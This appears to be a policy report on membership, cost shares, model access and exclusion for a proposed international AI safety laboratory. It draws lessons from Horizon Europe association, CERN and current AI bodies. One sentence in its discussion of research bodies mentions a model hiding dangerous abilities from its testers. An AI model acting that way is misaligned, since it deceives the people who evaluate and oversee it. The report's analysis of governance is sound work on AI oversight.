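# Membership, funding, access and exclusion in an international AI safety research body: lessons from non-EU participation in European science

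## What is an international AI safety research body, and why study European science programmes?

An international AI safety research body would be a laboratory that several governments set up and fund together. Its staff would do technical work on making advanced AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse, including tests for dangerous abilities. They would study frontier models, the most capable models of their time. People usually call the idea a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. According to GCSP, a Geneva security policy centre, the computer scientist Gary Marcus first proposed it publicly at a summit in the city in 2017. The label still has no fixed meaning. Some who use it want to pool money to train frontier models, while others want socially useful applications or basic research, including research on safety.

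The founders of an international AI safety laboratory would have to decide who can join, how much each member pays, who can use the models and computers, and what happens when members have disputes. European governments have argued over these questions for decades in science programmes that include countries outside the European Union (EU).

### The AI Safety Project

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four institutions that the world might want for advanced AI. One of them, the AI Safety Project, is the plainest example of a research body. It would have a large stock of compute (the chips and machine time needed to train, run and study AI models), its own engineers, and agreements giving it access to leading developers' models. It would recruit the best people in AI and AI safety to work together on how to build and release advanced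 systems so that they are reliable and harder to misuse.

The economic case for an international AI safety research body is that safety knowledge is a public good. Everyone gains from it whether or not they paid, so each company and state has reason to spend too little on it. A common laboratory would pool contributions and spend enough to attract researchers who would otherwise work on something else. Chatham House, the London policy institute, suggests that it might produce, for example, benchmarks for model robustness, auditing tools, and datasets for detecting harmful biases. The laboratory would also need staff to manage relations with companies and governments, and access to training data as well as finished models.

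Ho and colleagues expect the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to take the lead, with membership widening later so that other countries recognise and use the results. They think the Project need not be intergovernmental, so a company could be in the awkward position of helping to govern the laboratory that studies its own models.

They see two main difficulties. The first is that safety researchers may learn most when they work closely with the people building frontier models, and a separate laboratory would pull them away, though dual appointments could reduce this problem. The second, and harder, is access. A researcher with enough access could copy a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. A researcher could also imitate the model by collecting its outputs, or work out its design and training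 process. Companies guard all of this for commercial reasons, and some of it would be dangerous if misused.

Ho and colleagues propose four remedies: restricted membership, separate compartments for sensitive information, internal review, and structured access, which lets approved researchers use a model under set conditions without giving them its weights. Researchers can design tests for dangerous abilities, or attack a model to find its weak points, without the weights, through a software connection that only passes requests in and answers out. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, does require the weights, but perhaps not those of the newest and most sensitive models. Studying older models is useful only so far as they also show the behaviour that worries people.

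Ho and colleagues do not claim that the Project would be the best way to advance safety research, and they give no figure for its budget. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI and knew what companies would be reluctant to hand over, so their doubts about access deserve some weight.

### Research, regulation, inspection and development

A regulator writes binding rules and punishes those who break them. An inspectorate checks whether states or companies keep their agreements, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. A research laboratory has neither power. Its staff might find and publish evidence that a model hides dangerous abilities from its testers, but they could not stop the model's release.

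Much recent diplomacy concerns rules and inspection. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), heads of government and ministers from several continents ask United Nations members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross agreed capability thresholds. Such an institution would resemble the Advanced AI Governance Organization, another of the four institutions in Ho and colleagues' scheme, and would be very different from a laboratory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise treats national regulation, an inspection agency, a non-proliferation treaty and an allied development partnership as separate institutions.

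The essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that a laboratory would be a diversion and that inspection should come first. It proposes a treaty with red lines now and an IAEA-style verification body next. Its argument depends on the premise that AI safety is short of enforcement and political will rather than research. Anyone who accepts that premise should give a laboratory low priority. But inspectors can only enforce a red line if they have a test that reliably shows when a model has crossed it, and somebody has to invent that test. Chatham House takes the more moderate view that a research body would complement regulation but could not replace it.

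A network of national institutes is a looser arrangement. AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Some of them cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that the network's members have run joint tests. Each institute still answers to its own government and spends its own budget, so the network can put off most questions about shares and access that a common laboratory would face from the start.

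Finally, development projects exist to build frontier models. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *Building CERN for AI*, a plan for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They estimated that it would cost EUR 30–35 billion over three years, including about EUR 25 billion for data centres. A smaller project, the European Future AI Initiative, is already under way. Its seven founding countries, all in the EU, will combine public compute with private investment, according to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over EUR 1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

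The line between research and development is not always sharp. A body that trained its own frontier models could study them without asking any company for access, and Ho and colleagues accept that a development body could grow into a leading centre for safety research. In practice, the difference is mostly money. A laboratory that borrows models is much cheaper to run than one that trains its own, but it depends on the companies that lend them.

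### How the four decisions interact

Membership, cost shares, access and exclusion are linked. In the plan by Petropoulos and colleagues, for example, full members would vote and could use the models under the tightest security. Partial members would pay substantially less and would be limited to lower-security work, such as cloud-run products and non-sensitive basic research.

Suppose a country joins as a partial member because its scientists want to work on one line of basic research. Two years later, the laboratory's security staff reclassify that research as sensitive because it has begun to yield results that would help an attacker. The country's scientists lose the work they came for, but the country still owes the same fee and has no vote with which to object. If its government withholds payment, the other members must decide whether to suspend it, so a dispute over access could end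 in exclusion. If the founders set the fee before settling who decides what counts as sensitive, members cannot know what access they are paying for.

### Four European programmes

The Framework Programmes are the EU's multi-year research funding programmes. The current one, Horizon Europe, has a budget of EUR 95 billion for 2021–2027, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has proposed EUR 175 billion for its successor (Renda, Yeung and colleagues, 2026, *Globalising FP10*). Through an agreement called association, a country outside the EU pays into the programme and its researchers can win grants much as EU researchers do. In April 2026, 22 countries had this status.

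CERN, founded in 1954, builds and runs particle accelerators that no member could have afforded alone. CERN's *Member states* records that twelve states signed its convention in 1953, and Cernipedia's *CERN Member States* lists 25 members in February 2026, including the non-EU states Israel, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. According to CERN, members pay in proportion to national income, while associate members pay less and receive fewer benefits. Each full member has one vote in the governing council.

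ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are the EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, and they supply much of their share as components rather than cash. It counts as European science because it is in France and the EU pays a large share of the cost, but its membership is global and includes rivals that are building a single machine together.

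EuroHPC is a joint undertaking, a legal form that lets the EU, participating countries and private partners run a programme together. It buys supercomputers, places them at sites across Europe and gives researchers time on them. Several countries outside the EU take part, including the United Kingdom, which joined in 2024.

### What the comparison offers

The non-EU participants in the early Framework Programmes were a few neighbours of the EU, and for years Israel was the notable exception to this regional pattern. By 2026 the associated countries included Canada, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. The terms of entry have changed repeatedly over that time, so the programmes offer several sets of terms to learn from.

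These programmes have also had serious disputes. Switzerland and the United Kingdom both spent part of the Horizon Europe period waiting for association, and Renda and colleagues conclude that even short periods of uncertainty did lasting damage to research networks and to trust between institutions. A founder of an AI body can learn more from such a dispute than from years of smooth cooperation, because it shows what members had been getting from the arrangement.

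British researchers won about EUR 7.8 billion across nearly 11,000 projects in Horizon 2020, which ran from 2014 to 2020. Canada and New Zealand both reported that their participation tripled or quadrupled within a year of association. These figures count grants and projects rather than discoveries, and Renda and colleagues draw partly on interviews with officials and research organisations from countries that had chosen to take part and had reasons to defend that choice. Still, the rise in participation just after association is fairly good evidence that associated status matters.

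According to Renda and colleagues, national evaluations consistently find that the value of association lies less in the money that comes back than in research networks, large joint projects, advanced facilities and some influence over priorities. This finding is especially relevant to an AI laboratory, where the equivalent benefits would be access to models, machines and colleagues. A member excluded from the important projects could reasonably feel cheated, even if it recovered all the money it paid in.

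### Where the comparison weakens

Horizon Europe is a grant programme, not a laboratory. When a country loses its association, its researchers lose funding and the right to lead projects, but they keep their own buildings and equipment. If it left a shared laboratory, they would lose access to the equipment too, and the laboratory would lose their staff. Hoos and Irgens, who lead the board of a confederation of European AI laboratories, use this difference to criticise the European Commission for describing grant calls and a series of supercomputers as akin to a CERN for AI. They credit CERN's success to a binding treaty, independence from industry and from any single government, a council that seats a scientist beside each political delegate, stable long-term money, concentration in one place, and the return of visiting scientists to their home countries. They are advocates interpreting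 a single success, and their main aim is European technological sovereignty rather than safety. But they are right that gr
ant programmes and shared laboratories differ, so the Framework Programmes are good evidence on fees and terms of association but weak evidence on how to run a shared laboratory.

AI research also moves faster than accelerator physics. The United Kingdom rejoined Horizon Europe in January 2024, three years into the seven-year programme. Physicists who plan an accelerator over decades can absorb a delay like that, though it sets them back. In AI, the same delay would span several generations of models, and the field would have changed substantially by the time a country returned.

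Particle physics also has few military uses, so CERN can share its results and admit guests freely. AI safety research is more sensitive, because someone who tests whether a model can help to build a weapon, and finds that it can, also learns a good deal about how to build one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that owners can keep people away from AI chips because chips are physical objects, but that restricting access to data, algorithms or trained models is much harder. If a country's staff copy a model's weights, the country still has the model after it leaves the laboratory, and expulsion cannot recover it, whereas a country that leaves CERN cannot take the collider. An AI safety body therefore has to rely on admission and day-to-day access rules for protection that CERN can get by suspending a member.

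The most awkward difference is that private companies hold most frontier models. CERN owns its accelerators and needs no company's permission to study particles, whereas a safety laboratory would study models that belong to companies and are subject to the law of the countries where those companies are based. In June 2026 an American export control decision led the AI company Anthropic to switch off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users. Aerdts (2026), the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, confirmed to parliament that Dutch and European users had abruptly lost access solely because of a domestic American decision, with no European say and no appeal. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. An international laboratory working on them that month would have had to stop, even if its members all agreed and had paid their contributions. To prevent this, the laboratory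 would need more than a treaty among its members. It would also need firm terms with the companies and a commitment from their home governments not to interfere with those terms.

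## How do non-EU countries take part in European science programmes?

Countries outside the EU can take part in Horizon Europe in three ways, none of which gives their governments a vote. A country can associate to the whole programme, associate only to the part that funds large collaborative projects, or stay outside and leave its researchers to join projects, usually at their own expense.

### Full association

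The European Union (2025) sets out who may associate in Article 16 of its Horizon Europe Regulation, the law that governs the programme. Some countries qualify through existing ties to the EU. These are the members of the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway; countries on the path to EU membership; and the eastern and southern neighbours covered by the EU's neighbourhood policy. Every other country must have:

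- good capacity in science, technology and innovation;
- an open market economy that runs on rules, treats intellectual property fairly, respects human rights and rests on democratic institutions;
- policies that actively promote its citizens' economic and social well-being.

Article 16 sets no threshold for any of these criteria, so the EU judges applicants case by case. It also requires democratic institutions only of countries without one of the existing ties. Egypt and Tunisia could associate as neighbours, under whatever conditions their earlier agreements with the EU set. If an AI body tested the politics of some applicants but not others, a government it rejected could fairly object.

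According to the European Commission's *List of Participating Countries in Horizon Europe* (EU Grants, 2026), organisations in associated countries take part on terms equivalent to those for organisations in EU member states, unless a particular call sets limits. They receive EU money directly and can lead projects. They also count towards the minimum size of a consortium, the group of organisations that applies together. A standard consortium needs at least three independent organisations in different countries, and at least one must be in an EU member state. The other two may be in associated countries. A British, a Norwegian and a Turkish university therefore cannot form a consortium by themselves, but any two of them can form one with a Portuguese university.

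Full association also gives access to the European Research Council (ERC), which awards individual scientists grants of up to EUR 7 million. Science|Business' *Horizon Europe now truly global what comes next* notes that British and Swiss institutions can host ERC grant holders, whereas Canadian and South Korean ones cannot. Even full association can exclude part of a programme. The United Kingdom's agreement covers everything except a fund that invests in start-ups, which temporary arrangements have covered since July 2026.

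### Association to Pillar II only

Horizon Europe has three main parts, called pillars. Pillar I pays for basic research and for researchers to train and move between countries. Pillar II, the largest, funds collaborative projects in areas such as health, climate, energy, food and digital technology. Pillar III supports innovative companies. Canada, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea have associated only to Pillar II, where their organisations can win funding and lead projects as EU organisations do.

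Renda and colleagues attribute the limit to the purposes of the other two pillars. Grants under Pillar I often require researchers to move to Europe, and Pillar III aims to build businesses rooted in the EU. This explains only part of the limit, because the United Kingdom has to meet the same three criteria as Canada yet has access to almost the whole programme. Article 16 lets the EU leave parts of the programme out of an agreement after weighing the benefit to itself, unless the partner is an EEA member or is on the path to EU membership. The difference between British and Canadian terms comes from EU policy and negotiation, not from the eligibility criteria.

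Science|Business warns that Pillar II association could lose value under FP10, the programme that will follow Horizon Europe in 2028. The Commission plans to reduce Pillar II's share of the budget from 54% to 43.4%, and critics complain that its grants are spread too thinly across very large consortia. However, because the proposed total budget is EUR 175 billion, Pillar II would grow from EUR 52.4 billion to about EUR 76 billion, giving partners more money to compete for.

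An AI body could also offer partial association, for example by admitting a country to research on test methods but not to work on the newest models. Partial association is easy to run in Horizon Europe because Pillar II has its own budget and calls. Restricting a country to some projects would be much harder in a single laboratory, where projects share machines, staff and findings.

### Taking part without association

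Almost any organisation in the world can join a Horizon Europe project once the project has its required EU and associated partners. An organisation from a country that has not associated normally pays its own costs, as most American participants have done. Some governments run national funds to cover these costs. The EU will fund such an organisation if the project cannot do without it, for example because it has rare expertise, data or a research facility. Organisations under EU sanctions cannot take part in any role.

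The EU also automatically funds participants from more than 110 low- and middle-income countries. Eligibility depends mostly on income, and politics affects it only through sanctions. EU Grants' list of eligible countries includes Belarus, Iran and North Korea, but not Brazil, China or India.

This arrangement is generous and carries little risk, because an outside partner in a health or climate project usually sees only that project's work. An AI safety body could copy it for research it plans to publish anyway, such as benchmarks. It could not sensibly offer the same terms for work on dangerous AI abilities, where an outside partner might quickly learn something harmful.

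### Consultation without a vote

Associated countries help pay for the programme but do not set its priorities. For countries that qualify under the three criteria, Article 16 forbids any agreement that would give them decision-making power. Their governments can still attend many of the meetings. The European Union's agreement with Canada (2024) admits Canadian representatives as observers to the committees that help the Commission run the programme. They receive the papers and may speak under the same rules as member states, except on points reserved for members or on parts of the programme that Canada has not joined. They must leave before a vote and are told the result afterwards. The terms for India are similar. In the Council of the European Union's *Annex to the Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations with India* (2026), EU governments told the Commission to offer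 observer status only in committee meetings on Pillar II.

Each agreement also has its own joint committee, in which officials from the EU and the partner country review participation, payments and the scope of association. The committee with Canada can adopt and amend protocols, the annexes that set terms for individual programmes, so Canada could join another EU programme without a new treaty. From 2028 it may also adjust Canada's participation fee. The committee deals with the relationship between Canada and the EU, and does not write the work programmes, which determine what research the EU will fund.

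These committees do not meet often. The British government's page on the UK's committee, the *Specialised Committee on Participation in Union Programmes*, lists meetings in December 2021, September 2022, December 2023 and December 2024. The first three took place before the UK's association began in January 2024. A joint committee can keep officials talking during a dispute, but it cannot settle the dispute if their political leaders want it to continue.

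In early 2026, Türkiye objected to a proposed spending change but had no vote with which to stop it. The Commission was considering whether to spend contributions, largely from Switzerland, on a biodiversity call and a new fund for growing start-ups instead of on training networks for young researchers. Türkiye, which has been associated since 2003, argued that it was less likely to win money from the start-up fund.

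The EU can defend this arrangement because it created the programme and would run it with or without partners, but this defence weakens as the partners' combined economy grows. Renda and colleagues calculate that if Australia, India and Singapore all joined, the associated countries would together have a larger economy than the EU. An AI laboratory founded by several governments would have no single owner in the EU's position, and states that supplied its money, chips or models would expect votes from the start. Observer seats would make more sense for countries that join later and contribute little.

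### CERN's members, associates and observers

CERN has a different structure, because its members own the laboratory together. Under CERN's *Convention For The Establishment Of A European Organization For Nuclear Research*, a state can join only if every existing member agrees. The president of CERN's governing Council must tell all members about an application at least three months before the Council discusses it.

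The Convention (British foreign ministry, FCDO, 1960) gives each member one vote, with two main exceptions. A state generally cannot vote on a supplementary programme, an optional activity outside the basic programme, unless it has agreed to help pay for it. A state also loses its vote when its unpaid contributions exceed what it owes for the current year and the year before, unless two-thirds of the members allow it to vote.

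CERN's Convention gives votes only to full member states. Associate members and observers can't vote, though observers can follow the Council's work. CERN opened membership to states outside Europe in 2010. In slides about its governance, CERN (2017) listed India, Pakistan, Turkey and Ukraine as associates, and Japan, Russia and the United States as observers. Cyprus, Serbia and Slovenia were associates in a preliminary stage before full membership, and Serbia has since become a full member.

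The preliminary stage would suit an AI body well because members could watch how a country handles confidential material before giving it a vote and fuller access. Horizon Europe has no comparable stage, since associated countries cannot earn a vote through good conduct.

The unanimity rule is harder to judge. In a laboratory with sensitive models, a careless new member could expose all the others to a leak, which is a good reason to give each of them a veto. But a veto also lets one government block an applicant over an unrelated dispute. Associated countries have no veto over admissions to Horizon Europe, so Canada could not have kept Japan out. An AI body might admit members by a large majority and reserve the veto for governments whose companies lend it models. This would create two classes of member, but it would tie the veto to the risk each government bears.

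Participation in CERN also involves more than state membership. In 2017 CERN employed about 3,200 people and had about 13,000 associated personnel, who were scientists, engineers and technicians attached to home institutions. An AI laboratory that worked this way would have to vet institutions and individuals as well as governments.

### From European neighbours to a global network

The first three Framework Programmes, which ran from 1984 to 1994, had no formal system of association. Renda and colleagues count between four and six associated countries in the fourth programme (1994–1998) and 15 or 16 in the fifth. Many of the new associated countries, such as Poland, Hungary and the Baltic states, were candidates for EU membership and used the programme to prepare for joining. The number of associated countries later fell for a time because several of these candidates became members. Israel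 became the first country outside Europe to associate in 1996, and Tunisia became the first African and Arab country to do so in 2016.

Horizon Europe broke with this regional pattern by admitting distant countries with strong science and no prospect of EU membership. New Zealand joined in 2023, Canada in 2024 and South Korea in 2025.

EU Grants listed 22 countries associated to Horizon Europe on 10 July 2026. Japan became the 23rd on 30 July, according to EUbusiness' *Japan officially joins EU's Horizon Europe research programme* (2026), and the total was unchanged in early November. Australia signed its agreement that month, as Eunews' *L'Australia entra in Orizzonte Europa, accordo con l'UE* (2026) reported, but is not yet associated. The Australian parliament must examine the agreement before it can take legal effect, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources'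 *About Horizon Europe*. India is at an earlier stage. According to Raj (2026), in *EU, India conclude horizon europe association negotiations*, exploratory talks began in February 2026 and formal negotiations in July, and association is expected in January 2027.

Australian researchers can apply from 1 January 2027 under the EU's transitional arrangements, which let organisations apply as if their country had already associated while the two sides finish the legal work. According to EU Grants' record of changes, New Zealand, Canada, South Korea, Egypt and Japan each spent six to ten months under such arrangements before their agreements took effect. Morocco has had them since at least January 2023, and its negotiations appear to have paused. An AI body could similarly let a future member propose projects early, but it should not give provisional access to model weights, because it could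 not take them back if the agreement was never completed.

Australia has gone through the association process to join for the last year of a seven-year programme. In Science|Business' *Australia’s top universities are paying €12 million from their own pockets*, Vicki Thomson, who heads a group of leading Australian universities, says that association gives the country "a front row seat" in planning the next one. Australia will have no vote, but it evidently thought the information and the chance to persuade were worth having.

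Participation does grow after association, but the percentages can make the growth look more impressive than it is. New Zealand's gains involve very few projects. In the Commission's data, its organisations took part in five Pillar II projects signed in 2023, 11 in 2024 and only six in 2025, although a New Zealand official told Science|Business that some 2025 projects were still missing from the data. Interest has clearly grown, even if the results are uncertain. Applications to the country's own fund for the overhead costs of Horizon projects rose from 43 for projects starting in 2024 to 142 for those starting in 2026.

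### Poorer countries

Renda and colleagues find that only about EUR 1 in every EUR 99 of Horizon Europe funding reaches organisations in low- and middle-income countries, and 36% of the eligible countries have received nothing. Where institutions from these countries do take part, they usually have secondary roles, while European partners lead the projects and dominate the publications. Most of these countries are automatically eligible for EU funding, so eligibility is not the main obstacle. An institution also needs equipment, staff who can write a proposal, and contacts in Europe who will invite it into a consortium.

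Association does not solve this. Tunisia has been fully associated for years and still struggles to use the money available. A poorer country may even lose something by associating. Before Egypt associated, its organisations were automatically eligible for funding and its government paid no contribution. Now Egypt pays, and in return its organisations can lead projects and compete in every part of the programme. That is a good exchange for a country with strong universities, but for one that lacks them, Renda and colleagues think the EU's programmes for investment abroad would help more.

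The same thing would probably happen in an AI safety body that opened membership to every country and did nothing else. Few governments have staff who can test a frontier model, and fewer have the compute. If the founders want poorer countries to do research as well as attend meetings, they will need to pay for fellowships and compute and reserve some leading roles for those countries. These countries also have knowledge that the laboratory would lack, such as how models fail in languages that developers rarely test.

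### The dispute over predictability in FP10

Association lasts only as long as the programme it covers. When Horizon Europe began in January 2021, all 16 countries associated to its predecessor had to become associated again. EU Grants' record shows Iceland and Norway back on the associated list in October 2021, Israel and Serbia in December, and Albania, Tunisia and Ukraine only in July 2022. Transitional arrangements filled much of the gap, but researchers planning a five-year project could not be certain of their country's status, and the same could happen when the next programme begins in 2028.

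Partners also worry about being excluded after they join. EU governments alone decide whether to close a sensitive call to associated countries, and they have excluded Switzerland and the United Kingdom from calls in quantum and space research. Such closures may become more common because the Commission intends FP10 to fund research with both civilian and military uses. In Times Higher Education's *New Horizon Europe rules could ‘weaken collaboration with UK’* (2026), groups of leading British and German universities warn that proposed rules favouring EU participants could harm cooperation in important fields. These universities have grants at stake, but they are also the ones that would have to find new partners.

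The European Parliament wants to limit the EU's freedom to exclude partners. Christian Ehler, who leads its work on FP10, proposed in March 2026 that the Commission be required to justify every exclusion publicly. Parliament has also proposed a "Trusted Partner" designation, which would be available only to countries that are already associated. Science Europe's *FP10 Position on Novel Association* (2026) welcomes the idea but points out that it would not fully deal with the slow process of association.

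Science Europe, which represents research funders and research organisations, proposes a new category of close association. Any country could qualify if it had taken part in earlier programmes over a sustained period, shared EU values, protected intellectual property and personal data, respected academic freedom and research integrity, and was compatible with the EU's strategic interests. Qualifying countries would associate faster and be eligible for all calls by default, with few restrictions. The EU would monitor whether they still met the criteria.

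Most of these criteria are neutral between countries, but two are less neutral than they look. Requiring a record of sustained participation favours Norway over India, however good Indian science becomes. Compatibility with strategic interests is a political judgement, so the EU could still turn away almost any country by deciding that its interests had changed.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the EU some discretion, because nobody can list in advance every reason a partner might become a risk during a seven-year programme. Early in 2026, for example, the United States threatened to take Greenland, a Danish territory, by force. Australia and the United Kingdom develop military technology with the United States through the AUKUS defence partnership, so an EU government might want to reconsider what it shares with them, even though neither has broken any rule. Fixed criteria would make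 that difficult. But discretion also deters participation, since a university that expects exclusion at any moment will not build a team around the programme, and neither will its partners.

An AI body that followed the Parliament's approach would admit countries case by case, then presume that a trusted member may join any project and explain each refusal in writing. If it followed Science Europe's approach, it would publish its criteria and quickly admit any country that met them. The criteria would have to concern AI, for example secure facilities, laws against the theft of model weights and a record of sharing test results. If the founders had full discretion, they could turn away any applicant without explanation. This would protect secrets but give outsiders little reason to prepare for membership or to trust the laboratory's findings.

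The best approach is probably to decide membership by published criteria and let members use their discretion over access to individual projects. A new member need not get immediate access to sensitive models, so admitting a country by mistake would do limited harm. Sharing model weights by mistake could do far more, so members should be free to refuse to share them. They should still have to give reasons, at least in confidence to the country concerned, because otherwise a government could pay for membership and be excluded from every important project without learning why.

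## Who belongs to the AI bodies that exist or have been proposed?

By December 2026, no group of governments had set up a shared laboratory for AI safety research. Governments had a network of national institutes, a new intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai and plans for a European laboratory that would build models. None of the three includes both the United States and China.

### The bodies that exist

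Governments agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to create what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was written shortly before the members first met in San Francisco that November. Kenya had joined since Seoul, while Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but took part only through the EU.

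France is therefore represented in the Network twice, through its own seat and the EU's, while Germany is represented only through the EU's. This hardly matters as long as members only compare methods and run joint tests. But in a laboratory where members vote, French officials would cast France's vote and also help decide the EU's. The founders of an AI laboratory should settle early whether EU countries join separately, as they do at CERN, or together, as they do at ITER.

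In 2024 the Network had no formal rules on who could join or how members would take decisions. Adan and colleagues saw it more as a gathering of separate bodies than as a single body. The lack of rules probably helped governments start quickly, but it left countries outside the Network with no membership criteria to meet.

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is more formal. China proposed it in 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote international cooperation on AI, global governance, and development that is beneficial, safe and fair. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, but WAICO operates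 outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among WAICO's founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The signatories include Ethiopia, Cameroon, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam followed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China had just become the first to ratify the agreement and that WAICO was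 not yet fully operating.

China's priorities for WAICO, which is not a research laboratory, are cooperation and help for countries in the Global South that want to develop their own AI capabilities. This is probably more useful to many of its members than tests of frontier models, which they do not build and have few staff to study.

None of the WAICO founders named above was an initial member of the Network, which suggests two rival camps, though the division is incomplete. Serbia belongs to CERN and is associated to Horizon Europe, and its government evidently saw no need to choose between European science and a Chinese-led organisation. An AI laboratory that handled sensitive models might force that choice, because other members would ask what Serbian officials could pass on.

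The third body is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). The Élysée lists seven founding countries: Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. They launched EFAI with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to Telecompaper, its purpose is to work on frontier models and make Europe less reliant on American and Chinese providers, so it is not a safety body. At the Paris conference where the founders announced it, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. She argued that Europe should therefore invest where its dependence was most dangerous, Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reported.

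It is unclear whether countries outside the EU may join EFAI. The United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland are not founders, although all three take part in Horizon Europe. Founders who want independence from foreign suppliers have some reason to be wary of foreign members, but British and Swiss researchers depend on the same American companies and might be natural partners. EFAI could also be useful to a safety laboratory without being a member of it. If EFAI builds a frontier model, safety researchers could request access from one more developer, based outside American and Chinese jurisdiction.

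### Two declarations in autumn 2026

Governments also signed two joint statements on frontier AI within seven weeks of each other. Neither created a new body, but the lists of signatories help show which governments might join one.

The first was the September call for control of frontier models, in which leaders and ministers raised the possibility of a new international oversight body. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries and the European Commission among the signatories, including Australia, Canada, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore and Spain. They wanted companies to test models before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks. They also wanted countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. A research laboratory could help with that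 last aim, but the body they had in mind would set standards and check compliance.

The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. An oversight body with only the September signatories as members would have no authority over most of the companies it was meant to oversee. It could still influence them, since they want to sell in Germany, Canada and Australia, but it would have to negotiate from outside the countries where they are based.

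Nine governments and nine companies signed the second statement on 9 November. The Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The governments were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

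France, Japan and the United Kingdom had not joined the September call. Germany, Australia, Spain and Singapore signed in September but are missing from the Paris list. Some governments may have had no one in Paris that day, so their absence need not mean that they objected. At least four countries (Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) signed both, and they are perhaps the most likely founders of a new body. All four have experience of European science programmes, but none is home to the largest AI companies.

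The Paris signatories agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and set up a shared public repository, which could hold benchmarks and testing protocols. They also recognised that the Network can help make evaluation methods and results comparable across regions. This work already covers part of what a safety laboratory would do, and a government that finds it sufficient may see little reason to pay for the rest.

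The commitments on access are weaker. Developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. A company that refused to let a laboratory examine its newest model could argue that it had kept this promise. The signatories went further on incidents. They committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, and recognised the value of classifying incidents the same way and sharing timely information about serious ones. They left open whether this needs a new cooperation mechanism.

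The American companies Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in Paris, although their government did not. So American companies will make at least loose commitments to foreign governments without waiting for their own. But Anthropic's signature could not have prevented an export control decision like the one in June 2026.

### Tiers and votes in the proposals

Adan and colleagues wanted the Network to admit more countries without slowing its work, and proposed three tiers of membership.

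| Tier | Who qualifies | Rights | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established AI safety institute or an equivalent body | Vote, lead working groups, use all shared resources | Take part in all activities and help to run the Network |
| Associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety is at an early stage | Join working groups, use some shared resources, observe decisions | Contribute to working groups and share relevant information |
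| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities and companies with relevant expertise | Join particular working groups or projects, use selected resources | Give expert advice |

Core members would also need strong cybersecurity, because they would see everything the members share. A small secretariat would include permanent representatives of the countries with the most developed institutes, probably the United Kingdom and the United States, and one to three other core members in rotation. This would put experienced people in charge, but it would also give two governments a lasting advantage based on how things stood in 2024, even though an institute that leads today may lose staff or political support. Founders who copied the idea could review the permanent seats every few years.

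The tiers give governments an incentive to create an institute, because doing so would earn their country a vote. Adan and colleagues warn that it could be wasteful for every country to build one merely to join, and suggest that regional institutes could represent several countries. This is sensible for smaller states, since five countries that could each afford two or three specialists might together afford a competent team.

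A weakness of the scheme is that the associate tier has two purposes. It is for countries that are new to AI safety, but Adan and colleagues would also use it for capable countries that core members distrust. A country new to the field can move up by hiring staff and building an institute, but even a very good institute would not get a distrusted country promoted, and that country would soon notice that the published criteria were not what kept it out. It would be more honest to set a separate security condition for core membership and tell countries if they fail it.

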